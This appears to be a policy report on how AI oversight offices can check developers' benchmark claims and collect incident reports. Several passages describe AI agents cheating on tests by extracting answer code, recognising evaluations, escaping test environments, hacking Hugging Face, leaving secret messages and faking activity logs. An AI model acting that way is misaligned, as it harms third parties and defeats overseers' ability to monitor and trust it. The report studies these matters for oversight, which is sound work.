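The number of staff often doesn't limit this kind of check. Once a test exists, the same few people can run 70 items or 670 if software can score the answers, the model is on sale or available to download, and the developer has explained how it got its own figure. The larger run mainly takes more computing power. With 670 items, the office catches four in five ten-point exaggerations, compared with half of all false claims in the invented audit programme. Staff numbers do limit the check when people have to write several hundred new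 tasks or read the model's work to see how it reached its answers.

### Sharing the cost between institutes

Building a benchmark takes the same work however many models it is used to test, so it makes sense for institutes to share one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good held-out benchmark takes 600 person-days to build and 10 more to run on each model. Building it and testing 24 models in a year would take 840 person-days, or about four full-time staff. If ten institutes built the benchmark together, divided the models among themselves and accepted each other's results, each would need 84 person-days, less than half a year's work for one person.

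Ten institutes already have a forum for this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its members are in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Governments set it up in 2024 under another name, and it completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. In October, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the UK and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, a much smaller step than accepting each other's results.

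Government institutes have gone further in sharing software. CAISI ran its step-by-step tests of DeepSeek V4 with an agent built into Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. To test GLM-5.2, it used an existing Inspect version of a science benchmark and rebuilt a hacking benchmark to run on Inspect. Agreements with developers may spread the work more widely. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft will work with CAISI on shared testing frameworks, datasets and workflows.

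Sharing a benchmark also spreads its errors, so if ten institutes rely on a faulty one, their agreement is no evidence that the result is right. Sharing also makes it harder to keep the questions secret, because they could leak each time another institute runs a closed model on computers it doesn't control. CAISI avoided this risk with the two Chinese models by downloading their weights. For closed models, institutes can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but they will also need to replace some of them regularly.

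### How the harness changes the score

The largest recorded effect of a harness on a frontier model's score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two headline scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for the model.

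| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Both headline scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. The Standard harness treats all models alike, so it is better for comparing developers. The Provider Adapter better shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two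 settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations made a large difference to Sol's score.

An oversight body should, when it can afford to, run a model with both the developer's harness, to check the developer's figure, and a common harness, to compare the model with others. ARC Prize's twelve published runs of Astra, six with each harness, cost about $360,000 in all. Spending that much to test one model on one benchmark would use 3.6 per cent of CAISI's annual budget, although one run with each harness would cost far less.

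The harness matters less on some other tests. Terminal-Bench gives models practical tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran version 4.0 with a simple harness that works with any model and measured 59.1 per cent for Astra and 39.9 for Sol. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the same test inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding software, the scores were 56 and 37. Both fell by about three points, so Astra's lead hardly changed. The test has only 66 tasks, so chance alone could also explain drops of this size.

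Even a few points can decide which company appears to be ahead. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for three Anthropic models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenAI reported 84.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, while Anthropic reported 88.0 per cent using a different harness. OpenAI reported 88.8 per cent for Sol, which is 4.5 points above its own figure for Mythos but only 0.8 points above Anthropic's. In an independent run reported in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Sol scored 85.8 per cent, three points below OpenAI's figure.

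Testing 670 items is enough to detect a three-point exaggeration, but a difference in test harness can produce the same gap. Adding items makes the office more certain that its figure differs from the developer's, but doesn't reveal the cause. The office should match the developer's harness before paying for a larger test, and it needs the developer's help to match it.

That help is sometimes missing. Nexairi describes how the researcher Borislav Mavrin reproduced OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified. He got 60.4 per cent, close to the published 60.7, but only after working out how the model used tools that OpenAI had not documented. OpenAI could have spared him that work with a page of instructions.

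Other parts of the set-up, such as the AI model that grades the answers, can matter very little. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a second AI judge regraded more than 437,000 stored answers from nine models on cybersecurity tests. The judges agreed on 99.6 per cent of them, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. For tests like these, an office can probably use any competent judge and spend its time on the harness instead.

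### Who decides what counts as cheating

The scoring rule can change a result even more than the harness. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

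METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Each estimate was also very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval was 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second, which was so wide because few long tasks were left after METR excluded the cheating. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

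An oversight body can set the rule in advance, as METR did, but it still has to find the cheating. Software can flag suspicious runs, but someone will need to read at least the unclear ones. A developer that checks its runs less thoroughly than the evaluator does will get a higher score without lying.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In using those scores, METR was only reviewing what OpenAI had reported. An evaluator whose own test fails can easily end up depending on the figures it set out to check.

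### How far developers' figures differ from independent ones

Single cases can't show whether developers usually exaggerate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on the GPQA Diamond benchmark with the score Epoch measured itself. The published score for GPT-5 was 85.7 per cent and Epoch's was 84.5. The largest gaps were for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's, and Mistral Large, whose published score came from a third party and was 2.7 points lower. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

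That conclusion is slightly too strong. Epoch's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a developer would have had to inflate a score by about 5 points before the comparison would have detected it. For the seven models whose developers published a score, those scores averaged about one point higher than Epoch's, which could easily be chance. The comparison rules out large inflation on one well-known multiple-choice test, where the choice of harness has little effect on scores.

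A broader comparison found a larger gap. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a research fellowship project, compared 194 pairs of scores, each pair consisting of a developer's and an independent evaluator's result for the same model on the same benchmark. Developers' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

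The five-point figure deserves some caution. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, language models matched up models and benchmarks that were listed under different names, and only 15 benchmarks had enough data. SPAR's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models. The page also describes a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0.

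Even if the average gap is accurate, it does not necessarily mean that developers lie. Developers naturally use the harness and settings that best suit their own model, while an evaluator who tests hundreds of models uses one set-up for all of them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it had to use a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. An evaluator who did not know about the prompt would have found a gap about as large as SPAR's average.

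In a smaller comparison with similar results, *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored several small open models under one protocol and compared 18 scores with those the models' developers had published. The median difference was about two points. Two programming scores differed by about 13 points, and in both cases the original scripts had generated or processed the answers differently. As a rough guide, an office should expect a couple of points of disagreement with an honest developer, and it should ask about the set-up before treating even a 13-point gap as a false claim.

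Most published scores never get an independent check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, which may have used a different set-up, and only eight reran the rivals under one set-up. A shared benchmark run by a public body would improve on this even if every developer were honest.

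### When the test itself is wrong

A benchmark can also mislead because some of its items are faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all ones that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), or about one in six of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could still score only about 84 per cent if all the faulty tests rejected its solutions.

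The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test items during training. Models could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass, because they knew details that the faulty tests required but the problem statement left out. The combination of contamination and faulty tests therefore rewarded memory over skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

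Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it published a second version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and it now lists the first version as old. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so an office checking a claim about FrontierMath has to find out which version the developer used. The change to Terminal-Bench was smaller. According to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updates the software that marks them.

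Errors may be harder to find in a private benchmark because fewer people can see it. CAISI's PortBench is protected from contamination, but a developer that disputes its score cannot inspect the tasks. An office could reduce this problem by letting a few independent experts examine the items in confidence and publishing items after it retires them. Who pays for a benchmark also matters. The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, which makes it harder to treat the benchmark as independent of OpenAI.

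Contamination can be unintentional, and the developer may describe it wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training items of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark. Anthropic then corrected the statement to say that it had also trained on the public test items, and replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from ARC Prize's semi-private items, on which it had not trained. An outsider could hardly have discovered the mistake, but the semi-private items made it fairly harmless to anyone assessing the model's ability.

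### Chosen results and worn-out tests

A developer can mislead by reporting results selectively, without training on the test or misreporting a score. If it runs a benchmark five times, with results that vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, and publishes the highest, the published figure will be about 2.3 points too high on average. It can gain more by choosing among benchmarks, as DeepSeek's case suggests. An office can counter this by running the same benchmarks on every model, whether or not the developer has reported a score.

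Z.ai's report on GLM-5.2 left out more. It gave no benchmark results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to check on these subjects and had to produce the first figures itself. Z.ai did claim that the model's coding ability lay roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for a similar number of tokens. On PortBench, which tests rewriting programs, CAISI measured 42 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 61 per cent for Opus 4.8. The standard errors were about four points each, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance, but PortBench doesn't cover all of coding.

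A benchmark also becomes less useful once it is saturated, which means the leading models all score so near the top that it no longer separates them. By October 2026, the top three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had scores between 85.8 and 87.6 per cent, according to Vals AI. The test has 89 tasks, so the three models were less than two tasks apart. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Faulty items also matter more as scores approach the top, because they make up a growing share of the models' remaining errors.

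Artificial Analysis replaced the same test with version 4.0, on which Astra led with 59.1 per cent in September and Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67.2 per cent by late November. An institute should therefore treat test-writing as recurring work. In the invented example, building a new benchmark every year takes more than twice as much work as running it on all 24 models, so the case for sharing benchmarks gets stronger as models improve faster.

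### Models that recognise a test

Benchmark scores are useful to an oversight body only if the model behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report (2026) found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. METR also observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently on it, and the effect on the score depends on what the test measures. A score for legitimate programming skill may still be sound, because the model usually has little reason to do badly. On a test of a dangerous skill, however, it might hold back, and on a test of good behaviour it might behave better than it would with customers. Adding test items does not help, because the model may recognise all of them. Evaluators can make tests more like real work or compare the results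 with records of actual use, but an oversight body will usually have to ask the developer for those records.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra contains a claim of this kind. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in production, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. An oversight body could repeat the test and confirm both numbers, but it would still not know whether Astra behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested.

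The number of test runs also limits what a benchmark can show. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would misbehave in about 30,000 of a million customer tasks. To lower the upper bound to one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

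### What a score can and cannot show

A good score on held-out items shows that a model can perform at least that well with the harness and budget used. Before the office can count the score as verifying a claim about performance, the evaluator has to rule out cheating, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure.

A low score is much weaker evidence of what a model can't do. Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its reasoning between moves, but its Standard score alone might have suggested that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond it. A developer that says its model is too weak to help with a cyberattack is making a claim about the most the model can do, which a benchmark can refute but not prove. The claim becomes more credible if an office tries better harnesses, larger budgets and further training and the model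 still fails, though the office can never be sure that nobody will find a better method.

Benchmarks are even less suited to showing that safeguards hold. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software without an overtly malicious purpose. An office that had run only the first test would have thought well of safeguards that a user could avoid with a slightly different request. Users can also download GLM-5.2 and modify it to remove the refusals altogether.

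An oversight office can still use fixed tests of safeguards to screen models with little effort. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with its own test of common attacks. If a model fails such a test, its safeguards are poor and the office can act without further work, but a pass shows only that the model withstood the particular attacks tested.

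A public model's score also does not apply to unreleased models, which an office can test only if the developer hands them over. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI could measure what those versions could do, but it could not tell from the scores whether the company had a stronger model it had not submitted.

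## Pooled reports and what they reveal or miss

An oversight office depends on someone reporting what recently went wrong inside a company, because benchmarks can't reveal it. In pooled reporting, developers and others file reports in a common format to one place. By comparing many reports, a few officials can learn things they could not learn from one, though pooling does not ensure that any single report is true.

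### What one register adds

Suppose AI agents sometimes escape from their test environments. If each developer describes these escapes on its own blog and in its own words, officials have to search for the posts and guess which ones describe the same kind of event. On a common form, developers would state when the incident began, when staff noticed it, which model it involved, which safeguards they had switched off and whose systems the agent reached. One official could then rank eight developers by how long they took to notice an escape, and ask the slowest one to explain the delay.

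Raw incident counts would mislead, because a company finds more incidents if it watches its agents closely or runs more of them. In a hypothetical case, one developer has 12 incidents in 3 million agent runs, or 4 per million, and another has 4 incidents in 200,000 runs, or 20 per million. If the reporting form leaves out the number of runs, the second developer looks three times better, even though its incident rate is five times higher.

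One developer's report can also prompt others to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic found its own three break-ins by reviewing past evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in August.

Contradictions between independent sources are useful too. Hugging Face had its own logs of the break-in, and it published what it knew five days before OpenAI said whose models were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models had carried out the hack. An office that held both companies' reports could compare the times directly. Californian legislators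 had to work from blog posts and press articles. Their background paper dates the evaluation to late July but quotes an article that puts the hacking between 9 and 13 July.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no channel for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

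The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before a report enters its database, and the FAA does not use the reports against pilots unless they involve accidents or crimes.

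Pilots also benefit from reporting. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes the fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from somebody else. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude knows that radar has probably recorded it, so filing a report is an easy precaution. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years cannot use it.

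Some of this would transfer to AI. The UK institute and CAISI cannot fine anybody, so either could collect reports as NASA does. Anonymity would be harder because there are so few frontier developers that describing an incident would often identify the company. A waiver also suits a person who made a mistake better than a company that decides how much to spend on security. If an office waived penalties for every reported incident, a developer could report incidents instead of fixing their causes. The FAA's five-year condition is a reasonable answer to that problem.

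California offers developers confidentiality but no waiver. The California Legislature's bill exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. In November 2026, however, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint relies partly on a count of incidents that OpenAI itself gave investigators. The suit may well be justified, but other developers' lawyers will have noticed that OpenAI's own disclosure was used against it. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had warned in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

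Individual engineers are more like pilots, in that they see near misses and may fear for their jobs if they mention them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to California's law narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who merely notices one may not be covered. New York's law contains no whistleblower protections, as Kwon and Casper point out, although tech workers can write to the attorney general through a portal.

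### What developers must report, and to whom

The three state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, define a "critical safety incident" identically. Arnold and Llerena went through the definition, which has four parts:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
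- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Secondary accounts often get these thresholds slightly wrong. The Assembly's background paper lists only death, injury and damage above $1 billion. It omits the fourth part, the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed.

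| Rule | Whom it covers | Deadline for an incident report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500m in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); law enforcement in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same thresholds | 72 hours | DIGIT |
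| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The revenue threshold matters less for incident reporting than for the other duties California imposes on developers. According to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis of the bill, any frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its size. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments when they release a model, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains.

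The EU's definition is wider than the American one. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that have signed the code of practice have two days to make a first report of an infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category would arguably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

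Kwon and Casper note that the EU requires providers to report incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. The EU requires less complete documentation for models that providers use only internally. The main document for these models is a general description of how the company manages risk, whereas providers must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report when they put a model on the market.

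California requires developers to report somewhat more about internal use, but a large developer need not submit its risk summaries quarterly. It may choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing, according to the statute quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If developers choose different schedules, their summaries will cover different periods and be harder to compare. The law also requires only a summary of "any" assessment the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company gains by assessing less when its duty to report depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum.

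Two other provisions affect how complete California's register can be. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets members of the public report incidents through the same mechanism as developers, which gives Cal OES a second source at almost no cost. But Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, and *SB 53* does not require that reports made under the federal rule also go to California. The register could therefore be empty even while the law is in force.

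### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53

OpenAI did not have to tell California that its models had hacked another company. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception part of the definition of a reportable incident could apply.

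Arnold and Llerena examined its three conditions in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public facts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The second condition was arguably met, because the evaluation was designed to test hacking skills in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The third condition, increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to judge. An incident that causes little financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than one that kills 50 people, but almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase catastrophic risk.

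The evidence on deception later became stronger. Mission Local reported in September that METR's investigation found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes the first condition much easier to meet, so the case now depends almost entirely on the third. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether agents that attack a company without instructions demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

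A developer has to answer these questions before it files anything. Arnold and Llerena object that this reverses the purpose of reporting, because officials need the report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous. It also leaves the decision to the developer, which knows the most and has the most to lose. Economic theory suggests that an inspector should concentrate on the reports that reduce a developer's obligations, but if a developer decides that an incident does not qualify, there is no report to check.

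An office could close part of this gap by requiring every developer to file a return each quarter, even if it had no incidents. When a developer files nothing, it may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or chosen not to report them. A signed return stating that there were none is a claim the developer can be penalized for if it is false. At present, even legislators cannot tell what a lack of reports means. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

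### What the proposed amendments would catch

OpenAI itself asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit that description, and the three incidents that Anthropic found probably would too.

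Many other incidents would not. According to IBTimes UK, the attorney general's complaint alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a person stopped it. Nothing in that account suggests that the agent obtained a third party's confidential information. An oversight body would still want to know about the incident, because the delay is evidence about how well OpenAI's new safeguards worked.

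Governor Newsom has considered a wider definition of an incident. His September order asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. On 18 November the governor published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. These are proposals, and SB 53's threshold will not change until the legislature acts. The two laws Newsom signed in September set standards for outside auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits,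 assessments*, but do not change what counts as an incident.

Loss of control is hard to define, so a law that depends on it could have the same problem as one that depends on deception. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when either occurs, but also when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure.

A definition this wide could overwhelm a small office. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of one serious incident could take weeks or months. If each incident took two investigators a month, 80 incidents would take more than 13 person-years. Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice first and a fuller report later, or only when officials ask for one. Officials could sort the short notices in minutes and keep their investigators for the few that matter. The notices would need to include better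 questions than current laws require, since a developer can now comply by giving little more than a date and a brief summary.

### What the published record shows

Cal OES does not have to publish any totals until 2027, when it begins sending annual reports of anonymised, aggregated information to the legislature and the governor. So far the public has learned more from voluntary exercises than from the law.

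The most informative of these is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. According to The Decoder's account of the report, there were 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or gave themselves greater permissions, while others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

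This is pooling on a small scale, and it worked two months before the Hugging Face breach drew wide attention to the subject. An official who read the report in May would have known that escapes had happened at more than one company. But the total of 44 is not a rate, and the four companies volunteered. NASA similarly warns that pilots' reports show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Comparing METR's 44 with the number of reports at Cal OES would also be unfair, because METR did not require anyone to have been hurt.

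Voluntary disclosure can leave out much. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents to the public. No court has tested the allegation, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI answered that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and that every major laboratory has found it. If OpenAI is right about the other laboratories, the companies that have published the fewest incidents deserve more questions.

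The Foundation Model Transparency Index pools public disclosures, scoring companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their data, models and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall reflects new indicators and newly included companies, so it does not prove that each developer became more secretive. The index still gives a small office a ready list of what each company leaves out. But because it measures only whether a company has published something, a false statement can earn the same point as a true one.

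Public collections of AI incidents have a different gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from systems already in use. The database did not track near misses or unexploited weaknesses, which would make up most of a register of reports from frontier developers.

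### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

An office with two separate lists of incidents can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch.

In an invented example, developers report 20 incidents in a year. Outsiders such as hacked companies, researchers and journalists report 15, and 6 incidents appear on both lists. Developers therefore reported 6 of the 15 incidents that outsiders found, or 40 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 20 reports imply a total of 20/0.4, or 50. The general formula is

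N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. The lists contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different incidents, so an estimated 21 remain unknown.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 47, with a 95 per cent range from the 29 incidents already known to about 67. A small office could still use the result to judge whether it is seeing most incidents or only about half.

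The larger problem is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent, so that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. The table uses invented figures to show what can happen when this is false.

| Situation | Developers report | Outsiders report | On both lists | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
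| Developers also report incidents once the press has found them | 26 | 15 | 12 | about 33 | 50 |
| Most incidents leave no trace outside the company | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Outsiders look mainly for incidents that developers have not reported | 20 | 15 | 3 | 100 | 50 |

In the second row, developers file six extra reports about incidents that outsiders have already exposed. The number of known incidents is still 29, but the estimated total falls to 33, so the register appears almost complete. Developers would look more open without having disclosed anything new.

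The third row is the most worrying for frontier AI. Of the 100 incidents, 25 leave traces on other people's systems. Outsiders find 15 of those 25 and none of the other 75, while developers report 10 from each group. The expected overlap is 6 incidents (10 × 15/25). The office therefore sees the same figures as in the original example, and its estimate misses half the incidents. It cannot detect the error with better arithmetic, because nothing in the two lists distinguishes the two situations.

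The estimate also depends on matching reports correctly. If officials miss two of the six matches, it rises from 50 to 75. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports so that they have less to fear from filing. That may well produce more reports, but officials could not match a combined report to an outsider's account. The office could avoid this by keeping identifiable reports itself and anonymising only what it publishes.

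An office can reduce the bias by recording when each report arrived and counting a developer's report only if it came before any publicity. It can also estimate visible and purely internal incidents separately. For the internal ones it needs a second list from someone inside the company, which is a practical reason to protect more whistleblowers than SB 53 does. Without such a list, the office should say that its estimate covers only the incidents that outsiders could have found.

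### Whether reports help an agency that cannot check them

Kolt and colleagues argue that reports make everyone more aware of new risks, push careless developers towards better practice, and give officials the knowledge they need to write sensible rules. Some of the group worked at Google DeepMind, and one, Gillian Hadfield, later advised on California's November recommendations.

Under the scheme, governments would receive details of training runs, planned uses and the most advanced systems. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, including near misses. Developers could learn from each other's incidents, much as airlines do, but only if they contributed to the pool. This gives companies a reason to join even without penalties. It gives them less reason to be candid, since a company could report trivial incidents and still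 read about everyone else's serious ones.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They accept that disclosure is easy to introduce, because the agency can leave data collection to companies and does not need to understand the technology in detail. But the agency then has to know what to ask for and whether the answers are true, which takes auditors, inside informants and money. They argue that disclosures work best when readers can understand, verify and act on them.

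Their warning about verification comes from food labels. American regulators stopped testing random samples of food, and government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Government agencies also report incompletely. When a presidential order required federal agencies to list their own uses of AI, at most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list. Customs and Border Protection initially omitted its facial recognition system, although it had no competitors to hide the system from.

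Evidence from financial markets is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite one study in which new accounting rules mainly benefited countries that also strengthened enforcement, and another in which hedge funds reported more accurately without stronger enforcement. The hedge funds had sophisticated investors who could use the disclosures themselves. AI customers may care little about risks to other people, so the first study is probably the better guide for safety reports.

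The two sides are closer than they first appear, and disagree mainly about how useful a report is before the agency can check it. Kolt and colleagues want reports to go to government bodies with technical skill, secure systems, legal authority and independence, and they admit that governments will need time to build them. Guha and colleagues think a system for reporting harmful events, like the one for drugs, would teach officials a lot about AI.

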